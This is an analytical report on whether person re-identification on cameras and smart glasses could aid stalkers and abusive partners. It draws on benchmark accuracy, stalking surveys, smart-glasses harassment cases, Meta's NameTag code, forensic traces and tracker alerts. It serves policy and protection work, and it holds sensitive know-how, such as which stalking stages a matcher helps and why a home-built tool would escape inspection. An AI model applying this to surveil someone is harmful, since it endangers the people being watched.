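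A camera's owner could recover part of the lost accuracy by adapting the network to its new location. Some methods do this with unlabeled pictures from that location, grouping them by similarity and training the network on the guessed identities. *MDA framework* (2026) compares several such methods. Adapting from MSMT17 to Market-1501, they reach 81 to 83 mAP, against 59.5 for the model above, which was trained without pictures of the new location. Adapting from Market-1501 to MSMT17, they reach only about 30 to 32. A front-door camera collects unlabeled pictures of passers-by all day, which could be used for this training. Training takes much more computing than matching and would probably need a desktop computer, but the owner would only have to do it occasionally.

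The benchmarks are also harder than matching at a front door in one respect. In the standard test, as Nir and colleagues describe it, the gallery holds pictures from other cameras, whereas a home camera mostly compares people with its own earlier footage, taken from the same angle and against the same background. That should make matching easier, although Brkljač and Brkljač still got duplicate entries from a fixed camera when people turned around.

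Dominguez-Dager and colleagues ran their models on CHIRLA, the closest published test to long-term use in a small place. Its seven cameras followed 22 people around an office over seven months, and the participants changed clothes between sessions. No publicly released re-ID model has been trained on it. SapiensID ranked the right person first in 65.5% of searches for people who reappeared within the same session, and in 35.5% of searches across different days. The second figure is poor for a dataset of only 22 people.

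Accuracy improved when the researchers added Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, to choose among the candidates that SapiensID and DIFFER proposed. Nobody had trained it for re-ID or on these pictures. Rank-1 rose to 77.4 within a session and to 46.9 across days. The setup used two data-center graphics cards, so a doorbell could not run it, but the researchers hosted the model themselves, so no outside provider could see what it was comparing. When the two re-ID models agreed on the top match, they were right about 75% of the time on average, so the researchers could use the larger model only for disagreements, which cut its workload by 40%.

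### Whose errors the averages hide

Rank-1 and mAP average over everyone in the test, so a model could fail far more often for one group than for another and still score well. Comparing error rates across demographic groups would require each group's false match rate and share of missed matches at the same threshold, which the scores above don't include.

The results give some reason to expect accuracy to differ between groups of people. Market-1501, DukeMTMC and CUHK03, another common test set, were all recorded on university campuses, so the people in them are presumably mostly young adults. Balasubramanian's comparison also includes IUSReID, introduced in 2024 as a benchmark for people in modest attire. CLIP-ReID scored 13.9 mAP on it, against 50.6 on Market-1501. This compares datasets rather than groups of people, and Balasubramanian describes IUSReID as full of half-hidden bodies, sharp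 lighting changes and odd viewpoints, any of which would lower the score. But loose clothing that covers the hair and the outline of the body removes cues a matcher relies on and makes different people look alike, much as uniforms do.

False matches probably also occur mostly between people of the same sex and apparent ethnicity. In an example from *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), a model that explains its decisions in words rejected a match between two people in near-identical clothes because it identified one as an Asian woman and the other as an Asian man. If a system treats sex and apparent ethnicity as evidence of identity, the people it mistakes for its target will usually share those traits with the target. It would therefore make more false matches in a neighborhood where most people share them than in a mixed one.

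### When the person may not be there

All the scores so far come from closed-set tests, in which the person in the query is certain to be in the gallery. The model only has to rank the gallery images. It never has to decide that nobody matches, as it would for nearly everyone who walks past a camera. A high rank-1 score therefore doesn't show how often the software would raise a false alarm. *Thinking Before Matching* points out that galleries in practical use usually aren't guaranteed to contain the person in the query.

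An accident in the same work shows how misleading a single accuracy figure for matching can be. To prepare a model for real conditions, the researchers had it judge whether two pictures showed the same person. Of the pairs drawn at random, 99.83% showed different people, and the model soon learned to answer "no" every time. It would have been right 99.83% of the time without ever recognizing anybody.

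What matters for an alert is the hit rate, meaning the share of the target's appearances that the software catches, together with the false match rate and the number of other people who pass. If one target is among N passers-by, and the software compares each of them with the target once, the share of alerts that are right is roughly

h / (h + (N − 1) × f)

where h is the hit rate and f the false match rate.

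The benchmarks don't report hit rates or false match rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the software has a hit rate of 90% and a false match rate of 1%. If the target is one of 1,000 people who pass the entrance to a busy station in an hour, the software produces an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about ten false ones, so an alert is right about 8% of the time. If she is one of 20 people on a quiet street, the same software produces an average of 0.9 correct alerts and 0.19 false ones, so an alert is right about 83% of the time. At these rates, an alert is as likely to be right as wrong when the target is one of about 91 people.

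| Invented matcher | Hit rate | False match rate | Alerts right, one of 1,000 | Alerts right, one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 1% | 8% | 83% |
| Same matcher, higher threshold | 60% | 0.1% | 38% | 97% |
| Weak matcher | 50% | 5% | 1% | 34% |

The higher threshold causes more missed sightings, but this matters little to someone watching a street that a woman walks down every day, since she will be back tomorrow. The weak matcher is useless at the station, but on the quiet street about one alert in three is correct, which is enough for a user who checks the pictures.

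False matches add up faster for a camera that stores everyone it sees, because it compares each newcomer with its whole gallery. With 50 people stored and a false match rate of 1% per comparison, a newcomer has about a 40% chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Real errors are not independent. A neighbor whose coat and build resemble those of the person being sought may trigger a false alert every morning, while another neighbor never does. On a small street, this could make the software less accurate than calculated, but the user would easily notice the repeated false alerts and could ignore them after a few days. The harm falls on the neighbors, whose pictures and habits are shown to someone looking for another person.

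Limiting the search by time reduces the number of possible matches, as limiting it by place does. If the woman usually passes between eight and half past, restricting alerts to that half hour removes most of the false ones without changing the model. Software can also use timing automatically. Asperti and colleagues describe a system that uses the time between two sightings and the cameras involved to estimate how likely the sightings are to show the same person, and combines that estimate with visual similarity.

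Matchers lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on and when people change clothes, but these losses limit searches of crowds much more than they limit a camera pointed at one front gate. Someone who already knows where a person lives or works, as an abusive partner often does, can therefore use a matcher that would be worthless for finding that person in a city.

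## How stalkers and abusive partners could use it, and what the cases show

A woman's former husband and a stranger who has noticed her might both want a camera that tells them when she appears. A rule against software that looks up names would hinder only the stranger, who knows her coat and roughly what time she walks past his gate. Her former husband already knows her name, her employer and where her sister lives.

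### The stranger and the former partner

A stalker who doesn't know his victim can use re-ID to find her again without learning her name. A ban on naming still gives her some protection, because a name can lead to her home address, workplace and relatives. Without her name, he can recognize her only where he already has a camera.

The former partner has all of that information, so the ban does not hinder him. He probably also has photographs of her in many different clothes, and a gallery with several outfits makes matching much easier. He can type in her name himself, as owners of Blink cameras do for familiar faces, or leave the entry unlabeled, since he knows whom it shows.

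Many stalkers fall somewhere in between, such as a colleague or neighbor who knows the victim's face and one place she has to be every week. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or older were stalked within a year, according to a survey that the US Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women (2022) sent to Congress. About 67% of them knew the stalker, who was an acquaintance in 38% of all cases, a current or former partner in 25% and a relative in 5%. Another 18% said the stalker was a stranger, and 14% could not say what their relationship to the stalker was.

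In the National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey's *2016/2017 Report on Stalking*, 43.4% of female victims in the United States reported that a current or former partner had stalked them in their lifetime, compared with 40.6% for an acquaintance and 18.7% for a stranger. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some women had more than one stalker. According to a summary of a later round, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men in the country have been stalked at some point.

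The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates from its survey for the year to March 2026 that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, about 1.9 million, experienced stalking in the last year. Of the 1.5 million victims in an earlier year, 21% were stalked by a partner or former partner and 9% by a family member (ONS, 2024). The rest include people stalked by colleagues, neighbors and strangers.

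The partners' share therefore ranges from about a fifth to over two-fifths, depending on the country, the period and whether the figures include men. The strangers' share is nearly the same in both US surveys, a little under a fifth. Even if everyone in the 2019 survey who couldn't identify their stalker had been stalked by a stranger, strangers would make up only about a third. A ban on naming would protect people stalked by strangers, and perhaps some of those stalked by acquaintances who know their face but not their name. It wouldn't protect someone whose stalker used to live with her.

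### Which parts of stalking it would change

Stalking usually involves finding out where someone is, learning her routine, following her and confronting her, though not always all four or in that order. Re-ID would affect some of these stages much more than others.

Re-ID on a private device helps a stalker least with locating someone. It can search only the pictures its own cameras have taken, so it mostly can't find a woman who has moved to another town. One victim quoted by ONS was moving to a new area and changing her son's school because of a man under a restraining order. He couldn't use a matcher to find the new school and would need someone to reveal it. In the 2019 US survey, 42% of victims of what it calls traditional stalking, such as following, waiting or showing up, reported that the stalker had pestered friends or family about their whereabouts.

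Learning a victim's routine is the part of stalking that a matcher would change most. At present a stalker has to watch in person, which takes time and may get him noticed, or scroll through hours of video. A matcher can do that work while he is asleep or at his job, and list the times she passed the camera. It could also show a former partner who visits her house and how often, and this may matter more to him than her own movements. The matcher's errors also matter least for this task, at least on a quiet street.

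Re-identification helps much less with following someone. A person close enough to follow a woman can generally see her, and a former partner can recognize her from behind better than any small network can. Glasses with a matcher might help a stranger who saw her only once find her again in a crowd, but the matcher would also make more false matches there.

A stalker can confront someone without software, but re-ID could help him time it. With a live alert that his target has just come through the gate, he could spend much less time waiting nearby, which would reduce the risk that a neighbor asks what he is doing there.

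The survey gives some idea of how common the affected behaviors are. It published most of its percentages separately for traditional stalking and stalking with technology, so the table recalculates them as shares of all 3.4 million victims. Many victims reported several behaviors.

| What the stalker did (US, 2019) | Share of all victims | What re-ID could add |
|---|---|---|
| Made unwanted calls or sent texts | 53% | Nothing |
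| Followed or watched the victim | 39% | A great deal for watching one place, little for following |
| Showed up at or drove past places | 33% | Knowledge of when she is likely to be there |
| Pressed friends or family for information | 28% | Almost nothing |
| Monitored her social media | 26% | Nothing |
| Waited at home, work, school or elsewhere | 21% | Shorter waits |
| Spied using technology | 18% | Searchable footage, where he used a camera |
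| Tracked her with a device or app | 12% | A partial substitute, in view of a camera only |

So re-ID would not affect the most common behavior, but it would make several others easier. The table can't show how many of these stalkers would bother to use it.

The software's errors could also cause harm in an abusive relationship. If it mistakes a visitor for someone the abuser has forbidden his partner to see, she may be blamed for a visit that never happened. A jealous abuser may have already decided she is guilty, and so be less likely to check whether an alert is right than a stalker who doesn't know his victim.

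### No documented case

As of early December 2026, no public record appears to document a stalker or abusive partner using body or face re-ID on a private device. The closest police reports, studies and news investigations concern people who filmed others, tracked them or looked up their names. None describes software that alerted a stalker that a particular person had come back.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The 2019 US survey asked about 12 behaviors, and a camera with re-ID would fall under spying with technology, alongside listening devices, ordinary cameras and phone-monitoring software. A victim who finds a camera pointing at her door may have no way of knowing what its software does. Most victims never go to the police, and only 29% did in the US survey. According to ONS, police in England and Wales recorded 142,918 stalking offences in the year to June 2026, or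 about one for every 13 people its survey counts as victims.

The simplest explanation for the absence of cases, though, is that misuse is rare. Home cameras that remember faces are already on sale, and if many abusers were using the feature, some would presumably have turned up in court by now. But the evidence also fits misuse that nobody looks for. Examining the software on phones and cameras that police seize in stalking cases would help distinguish the two, because a gallery of one woman's visits would be hard to explain innocently.

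### What people have done with camera glasses

Much of the recent evidence on strangers comes from smart glasses with built-in cameras, mostly Meta's. It shows how readily some men record women they don't know and what happens to the women afterwards.

Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney collected 350 Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026 for a preprint on what they call the "#RizzCam" ("rizz" is slang for charm). They found the videos, which show unsolicited approaches to women in public or semi-public places, by searching hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use. In a subset of covert videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, they classified around 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Women faced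 abusive comments online in around 43% of the videos analyzed, and some comments revealed personal details.

The press article *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) applies the 60% figure too broadly, to the whole collection of more than 350 videos. Neither the original figure nor this version measures how common harassment is among people who wear the glasses, because the researchers found the videos by searching pickup artists' hashtags. The sample also includes videos that looked staged or scripted, according to *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, from the technology news site 404 Media. The researchers kept these because it is often hard to tell whether a video is staged and because such clips may still make the behavior seem normal.

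The preprint also reports that harassment was more severe where the filming was more covert. That may well be right, but if the same person judged severity and covertness from the same clip, noticing a hidden camera could have made the rest of the encounter look worse. The main limitation for re-ID is that each video shows only one encounter, and re-ID matters only from the second encounter on.

Some women were later approached or recognized by people who had seen videos of them, and these cases are more relevant. 404 Media describes a BBC report on a woman whose phone number appeared with a video of her. She received calls for weeks, and men came to her workplace and repeated lines from the clip. *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) recounts the case of Toluwa, whom a man filmed in an airport lounge. She said she did not want him to share the video, but he posted it,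 it went viral, and strangers began recognizing her in public.

In Toluwa's case, viewers did the re-identifying, and they may not have known her full name. Her experience shows that being recognized again by strangers can be harmful even before anyone looks up an address. Recognizing her this way took a viral video and a very large audience. Re-ID would let one person recognize someone again privately, though only in front of his own cameras.

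In a London case, a man wearing smart glasses approached a woman the BBC called Alice in a shopping center, and his video of the conversation drew about 40,000 views. *New fear* (Stahie, 2026), a post on the security company Bitdefender's blog, summarized the BBC's investigation on May 8. When Alice asked the man to take the video down, he replied by email that removal was a "paid service", according to Vivek's *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real*. He told the BBC that the wording was a misunderstanding about editing services and that he meant his videos to be light-hearted and respectful. Legal experts in the BBC's report doubted that the exchange met the standard definition of blackmail, but thought that refusing to remove a video without payment could still count as a threat.

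TikTok removed the video for breaking its harassment rules and banned the account, but the footage later appeared on another site, according to Gizmodo's *Extortion Using Smart Glasses Is a Thing Now*. Gizmodo reported that police had too little information to start an investigation, while Stahie wrote that they had opened one.

The case did not involve re-ID, and the man's power over Alice came from the video, which she found herself. The case shows what a platform can do when it sees the material, and how little that may achieve once copies exist. Someone who keeps a private record of a woman's movements doesn't need to post anything, so even a partial remedy like TikTok's would be unavailable.

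Police in several countries have had other cases this year:

- In Milton, Georgia, police say a man used camera glasses to record a 13-year-old girl's bedroom window. A dog in the recording matched one they later saw in the suspect's home, according to WSB-TV's *Smart glasses used to spy into teen girl’s bedroom, police say* (2026).
- In Singapore, police are investigating a video of a man in smart glasses who allegedly trailed female students along a walkway to a train station, as reported in CNA's *Police investigating video of man in smart glasses allegedly trailing female students* (2026).
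- In Paris, prosecutors are looking into complaints that men filmed women secretly, posted the footage and made money from it, according to Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026).

These cases left traces that an on-device matcher might not leave. The Paris complaints concern videos the men had put online. A camera caught the Singapore suspect on a public path. In Georgia, the clue was a dog in the recording. A device that kept only embeddings and deleted the pictures, as the software described earlier can do, would not have preserved that clue.

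Politicians have mostly discussed filming with the glasses. Opening a House of Commons debate on November 4, 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Anna Sabine spoke about videos of women going viral after nights out, about consent, and about footage that may train Meta's AI, according to Hansard's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2026), the official record of Parliament. She did not mention that the glasses might recognize someone on a second meeting. In April, 75 civil liberties groups urged Meta to drop plans for face recognition in its glasses, warning that it could make stalking significantly easier, according to Sataua's *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (2026). The cases above don't yet demonstrate that risk.

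### The students who named strangers

The best-known demonstration of recognition through glasses identified people by name. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system called I-XRAY by connecting a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to PimEyes, an online service that searches the web for pictures of a face. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the system used a person's face to find their name, then their phone number, home address and family members, and the students tried it on people who didn't know about it. Collins writes that in several cases they approached the strangers and confirmed the details in conversation.

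Nguyen and Ardayfio said they meant it as a warning and did not release the code. According to Futurism, friends first suggested using it for networking and pranks, and others then raised the danger of stalking.

The demonstration shows that two students with consumer glasses and online databases could find a passer-by's name and address. A demo video can't show how often the system failed, or how well it would work on people with few pictures online. The system also depended on other companies' services. PimEyes received a search for each face and could in principle have refused the search or closed the account. On-device re-ID avoids this kind of provider monitoring.

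A stranger trying to locate a woman would find a system like this far more useful than re-ID. After one successful search, he would know where she lives and could do much of what a former partner can. This is a good reason to restrict naming, but other restrictions would be needed too, because re-ID would still let him learn her routine in places where he had already seen her.

### Trackers, home cameras and stalkerware

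Abusive partners already use technology heavily, and surveys show this more clearly than anything involving glasses. In the 2019 US survey, 22% of the victims of stalking with technology, about 610,000 people, reported that the stalker had spied on them or monitored their activities with tools such as listening devices, cameras, or monitoring software on a computer or phone. Software that secretly reports on a phone's owner is often called stalkerware. About 394,000 people, or 14%, reported that the stalker had tracked their location with an electronic device or app, and the two groups may overlap.

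These figures count home cameras together with stalkerware, and small Bluetooth tags together with GPS devices and phone apps, so they can't show which tool abusers prefer. The interviews took place in the second half of 2019, before Apple began selling its AirTag trackers in 2021, so the tracking figure may be out of date. It also doesn't cover what the software on a camera could recognize.

The survey shows that partners were more likely than strangers to combine traditional stalking with stalking with technology. Partners accounted for 35% of the 1.6 million victims who experienced both, 18% of the 1.1 million who experienced only stalking with technology, and 11% of the 680,000 who experienced only traditional stalking. These shares imply that about two-thirds of the people stalked by a partner experienced both. The same calculation for strangers gives about one-third.

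A likely reason is access, since a partner has handled her phone, may know her passwords and may have installed the camera over the door. Someone who already combines a tracking app with waiting outside her office is a plausible early user of re-ID, and a ban on naming wouldn't restrict him because he already knows who she is. In the survey, 67% of people who had experienced both kinds of stalking feared that the stalker would kill or physically harm them.

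Separation seems to be a dangerous time. In the same survey, 3.8% of separated people had experienced stalking within the year, more than in any other marital group and nearly five times the share among married people. A partner may also lose access to her phone and car at separation, which affects how much re-ID could add to his ability to track her.

### Whether cheaper tools make it redundant

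An abuser arguably doesn't need re-ID, because other tools tell him more. A tracker hidden in a victim's bag reports where she goes all day, while a camera covers one stretch of sidewalk. Stalkerware can show him her messages. Social media is often free to monitor, and one in four victims in the 2019 survey reported that the stalker did so. Re-ID is more limited than these tools, and it confuses people in similar coats.

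The reply is right about a partner who can still reach her belongings. Someone who wants to monitor a partner can already do so with little money or skill, which is a reason to doubt that re-ID will greatly increase the number of people who stalk. Taking re-ID away from a man who has that access may also achieve little, because he can go back to the tracker.

The reply is weaker once she has taken precautions. She can search her car, replace her phone and change her passwords, and her new phone may alert her to an unknown tracker traveling with her. Re-ID tracks her through cameras and needs nothing planted on her, so these steps would not reveal it. It may also cost the stalker almost nothing if it comes with a camera he bought to watch for parcels.

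He would still need to point the camera at a place she can't easily avoid. He may live on her street, or still control the camera at the house where she collects the children. In the 2019 survey, about 720,000 victims reported that the stalker had waited for them at home, work, school or some other place, so it is not unusual for a stalker to know such a place. The survey doesn't show how many of those stalkers had also lost every other way of watching their victims. Those are the stalkers to whom re-ID would offer something that a cheap tracker doesn't.

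## What can still be seen when nothing is sent to a server

A man's camera can alert him when his former wife comes to collect the children without sending anything to a provider. How much anyone else can find out depends on what they have access to. The software company has the code and the update system. A researcher can take the app apart, the police may seize the man's phone, and his former wife has only her own phone.

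### The company that made the software

Software that does its matching on the device may still report other things to its maker, such as how many alerts it has raised or whether the owner has switched a feature on. The maker decides what the software reports. Frigate's developers, for example, could learn little more than that someone downloaded the face models.

NameTag, a face-recognition feature that Meta built for its smart glasses but never released, would have matched faces on the phone, but WIRED found that Meta's servers could fill the phone's database of faces. With that design, a company knows whose faceprints it has sent to which customer, even if it never learns when the customer meets one of those people. It knows nothing about the faces the customer's own device collects unless the software sends them back. Meta would not tell WIRED whether any of the data would leave the phone.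 US courts have treated that question as the most important one in lawsuits over locally stored faceprints.

The maker of a home camera could try to detect stalking without collecting pictures by having each camera report how often it raised an alert for each stored person, with no name or image attached. A former wife being stalked might trigger two alerts a week, always on the same days, but so might a cleaner or a piano teacher. To distinguish her from them, the company would need to know who she was, or at least that she objected. It would then hold the kind of record about passers-by that on-device processing is supposed to avoid. A company could learn from such counts how many customers use a feature, but they would be a poor way to find the ones who misuse it.

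The maker does still control the next version of the software. Meta removed NameTag from its app with an ordinary update. An update goes out to every customer, so it is less precise than closing one account, and the company will usually need someone outside to point out the problem first. It also reaches only the devices that install it, so someone who runs free software at home can stay on the old version for as long as the hardware lasts.

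### How researchers found NameTag

An app is a bundle of files stored on every customer's phone. A researcher can download the bundle, unpack it, and read the code, alert text and model names without running any of it. Security researchers call this static analysis. Comparing versions shows roughly when the developers added each part, and running the parts shows whether they work.

NameTag first became public in February 2026, when The New York Times reported from leaked internal Meta documents that the company was developing face recognition for its glasses and might launch it within the year. According to a later WIRED article, one memo proposed releasing it during a "dynamic political environment", when privacy advocates would be distracted. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered two versions. One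 would recognize only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

After the leak, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate, and three senators wrote to Meta with questions. They were all responding to reported plans. Meta said publicly that it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

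By then some of the code was already on customers' phones. On June 4, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had put much of NameTag into Meta AI, the glasses' companion phone app, which had more than 50 million downloads. WIRED traced the first NameTag code to January and found the core components in place by May.

The phone would process pictures taken by the glasses. The app contained three models of about 100 MB. It turned a face into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers and compared that with the faceprints in a search index on the phone. If it found a match, the wearer would see a "Person recognized" alert. If it found none, the app saved the cropped picture of the face and its faceprint in a folder called NameTagsPending.

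NameTag matched faces, so it would not have recognized the woman in the green coat from behind. It was also designed to name people, with an alert meant to lead to a known person's profile. But most of the faces that pass a pair of glasses belong to people who are not in the wearer's database, and the app would have found no match for them. When it found no match, it saved a picture and a faceprint with no name attached, which is an entry in a re-ID gallery. To recognize a stranger at a second meeting, the app would only have needed to compare each new face with these entries as well as with the main index. Meta would not tell WIRED how long the app would keep the entries or whether they would ever go to Meta's servers.

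The security blogger Buchodi reviewed the code at WIRED's request and, in one test run, got the system to recognize a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault. The gallery must have held an entry for Foucault, which Buchodi presumably added. The run shows that the detector, the faceprint model and the search worked together on a real phone app. It doesn't show how often they would fail, because it used only one photograph, and a photograph is easier to recognize than a person walking past in bad light.

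It also doesn't show that anyone used NameTag. Meta never switched the system on for customers, who could not have reached it without specialized tools. It doesn't show whether Meta had already built a database of faces to send to phones, either. WIRED asked Meta about that and nine other things before publishing, and Meta declined to answer any of the questions.

Meta responded afterwards on social media. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, wrote that the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". The disagreement was partly about the word "feature", because Meta's customers had nothing to turn on, but the code on their phones could recognize a face.

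Meta removed the code the next day. The June 5 version had none of the face-recognition libraries, no "Person recognized" alert and no folder for unmatched faces. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had confirmed the original findings with its own static analysis, reported that the models and databases were gone too. WIRED found a few leftovers, including a label in a developer menu and a link meant to open a recognized person's profile, which pointed to parts that were no longer there. Stone said the following Monday that the work was purely exploratory and that "no final decision has been made", according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

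Bosworth said on a July 8 podcast that the feature would recognize someone the wearer had met in person with the glasses on and who had given their name, or whom the wearer had told the glasses to remember. Meta then stressed to WIRED that he had said this "would" be a great feature, that it would help blind people recognize those they had already met, and that the company was not building a central database of people. Bosworth's version is much narrower than one covering every public account, but it would still have to scan every face in view to find the few it had stored, so what it does with the other faces would matter just as much.

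WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reported that a version of the app Meta shipped in June still contained routines for loading software from Rank One Computing, which sells face recognition to police departments and the US military. WIRED also obtained the license, which allows up to 10 million face templates. That limit doesn't show that Meta ever assembled a gallery of that size, and Meta would not discuss the arrangement.

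In September, after NameTag's removal, two parents and their children sued Meta, accusing it of illegally using children's Facebook and Instagram photographs for the glasses' face recognition, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta called the suit "without merit". In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter about the camera glasses, asking for a reply by November 25 (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

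### What helped the researchers, and what they would miss

The first NameTag code appeared about five months before WIRED's article, and the code was removed one day after it. Inspection was slow to find the code even in an app with 50 million downloads, but publicity then brought a quick response from a company with a brand to protect.

Several things made NameTag easier to find than most re-ID software would be. Meta distributes the same app to everyone, so a researcher's copy contains the same code as a customer's. Meta's developers had named libraries in the June 4 version for face recognition, and neutral names would have made the search longer. The leak in February also gave people a reason to look. An obscure camera app with the same components might go unexamined for years.

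Finding a re-ID model in a device shows little about how people use it. Many home cameras contain one to merge repeated alerts about the same person, such as a gardener, and a researcher who unpacked the software would find what the manufacturer already advertises. Inspection is more useful for checking a company's claims, such as Plumerai's about biometric data.

Researchers have no access to a tool that someone assembles at home. OSNet, the small network that Qualcomm prepared for phones, is free to download, as are programs for detecting and tracking people. Someone who combines these with a short script has the only copy of the resulting tool, so there is no published app to unpack. The models on that person's computer may not look suspicious, since a general-purpose model for images and text can do part of the matching, and many people have one for other reasons.

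### What an investigator can learn from the device

An investigator who has the man's phone or home hub can learn about how he used the software. Depending on the software, the device may contain a gallery with the time of each sighting, a label such as a first name, a history of alerts and the reference picture he started from. If NameTag had gone live, its folder of unmatched faces would have contained pictures that an officer could simply look at.

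An examiner can test whether a stored embedding matches a particular woman, even if the software has deleted its pictures and nobody could recognize her from the embedding's 512 numbers. The examiner runs photographs of her through the model that produced the embedding and computes the similarity between the results and the stored numbers. That model is probably on the same device, since the software needs it for every new match. A different model won't work because each network represents people differently, so their embeddings can't be compared.

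How much a match proves depends on the error rates, as it does for a live alert. If the entry could belong to any of 20 people who regularly pass the camera, the chance that it is hers is 5% before the test. A match from the first invented matcher in the accuracy section raises that to 83%, the same as for an alert on the quiet street, but a jury would want stronger evidence.

The evidence also weakens with time, because the matcher fails after a change of clothes. Suppose the police seize the device in April and the entry dates from January. If the woman has given away her winter coat, the examiner may have no photograph that resembles what the camera saw, and the hit rate might fall from 90% to 30%. A match would then raise the chance that the entry is hers from 5% to only 61%, and a failed match would lower it from 5% to only about 4%. Faceprints stay reliable for longer, so a gallery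 of faces should be better evidence than one based on clothing and build.

The times of the sightings may be more useful as evidence than the embeddings. If one entry has 20 sightings, each within a few minutes of a visit that the woman can document from messages or a school timetable, the entry is very unlikely to be anyone else's. A stalker who wanted to learn her routine would have to keep those times at least until he had learned it.

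Even if the entry is hers, that doesn't show he was watching her. Cameras with familiar-face features save strangers by default, so an innocent owner may well have an entry for a neighbor he has never thought about. NameTag would have put entries for hundreds of strangers on the phones of ordinary wearers. The settings are stronger evidence, because it takes deliberate effort to set an alert for only one person or to build a gallery from a folder of old photographs of a former wife.

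Forensic examination requires a device that the examiner can open, before the owner has deleted the software. It also requires suspicion, because police don't search phones at random for galleries. Most stalking victims never go to the police, and a woman who doesn't know that a camera recognizes her has no reason to mention the camera. So forensic examination can support an existing case but will rarely start one.

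### How a phone warns someone about a hidden tracker

The person being watched has the strongest reason to check for tracking, and her phone automatically checks for one kind, coin-sized trackers such as Apple's AirTag. These don't need their own GPS or cellular connection. They broadcast short Bluetooth signals, which other people's phones detect, and those phones relay the location to the owner's app.

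A tracker in a woman's bag has to keep broadcasting, and her own phone is always within range. If the phone keeps detecting the same unfamiliar tracker as she moves around, it can alert her that the tracker is traveling with her. An AirTag that has been away from its owner for long enough also chirps when someone moves it.

At first only Apple devices gave these alerts. Google added them to Android in August 2023, and in May 2024 the two companies began supporting a joint specification. Under it, an iPhone or an Android phone warns its owner that an item has been "Found Moving With You", whichever company's phone the tracker is paired with. The draft specification at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes how manufacturers should make their trackers detectable. The blog post *Unwanted Tracking Alerts in iOS and Android* notes that the location networks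 remain separate.

The best measurements of how well alerts work are from shortly before the joint specification. In *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024) gave each of 50 employees at their research institute an AirTag to carry for two days or until their phone warned them. The researchers allowed two days because an AirTag changes its Bluetooth address every 24 hours, which could interrupt the phone's count.

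| Phone | Received an alert | Median wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 25 of 25 | 4 hours | 4 hours 58 minutes |
| Android | 14 of 25 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 11 hours 51 minutes |

The gap between the two systems is too large to be chance, but the groups were small. If iPhone alerts failed 11% of the time, 25 successes in a row would still happen about once in 20 tries. The true Android rate could plausibly be from about 37% to 73%. The Android average is far above the median because some people carried the tracker much longer before the alert came.

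The conditions were also favorable, because the researchers had checked that each phone had the right settings. Many participants had turned off Bluetooth, location services or notifications for unrelated reasons and would have missed the alert without this check.

Most alerts arrived after the participant got home. The delay is deliberate, because a phone that warned about every tracker on a crowded train would be useless. But *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) points out that a stranger who slips a tag into a woman's coat therefore learns her address before she learns about the tag. The delay harms her less if the tracker belongs to a former partner, who probably knows the address already.

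An alert also has to make sense to the person who gets it. *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, by Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues, describes a second experiment in which 19 people carried a disguised AirTag, believing they were in a study of activity tracking. Many disregarded the warning entirely. One mentioned switching off the phone as protection, which does nothing to the tracker. People who already knew about the technology or this sort of abuse responded better. The message said that an AirTag was moving with them and that its owner could see its location, but not that someone might be following them.

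More recent tests found that built-in alerts miss some brands of tracker. Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026), in *AirCatch*, carried trackers with an iPad and a Google Pixel phone and waited at least 30 minutes for an alert, sometimes over an hour. Neither device flagged tags from Samsung or Tile. The Pixel also failed to flag trackers that other manufacturers make for Apple's network. AirGuard, a third-party app, covered more brands and usually warned sooner. The iPad ran software from before the joint specification, so its results may not describe a current iPhone. But the Pixel ran Android 16, so it missed these trackers well after the companies had announced their cooperation. Turk and Hutchings (2024), in *Stop Following Me!*, had also found problems with the availability, usability and effectiveness of trackers' anti-stalking features.

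Faster alerts would bring more false ones. A writer for Android Authority whose household uses both iPhones and Android phones reported getting warnings about "unknown" trackers almost every day. Someone who sees that many will probably stop reading them.

### Why a camera gives no such warning

Tracker alerts work because a stalker's device must keep broadcasting near the victim wherever she goes. A camera can record her without broadcasting or following her. If it stores footage on a memory card or sends it over a cable, it transmits no wireless signal. Many home cameras do use Wi-Fi, so a phone could in principle detect one nearby. But each camera on the street stays in place as she walks past, so none shows the pattern of moving with her that triggers a tracker alert. Installing a matcher also need not change a camera's radio signal.

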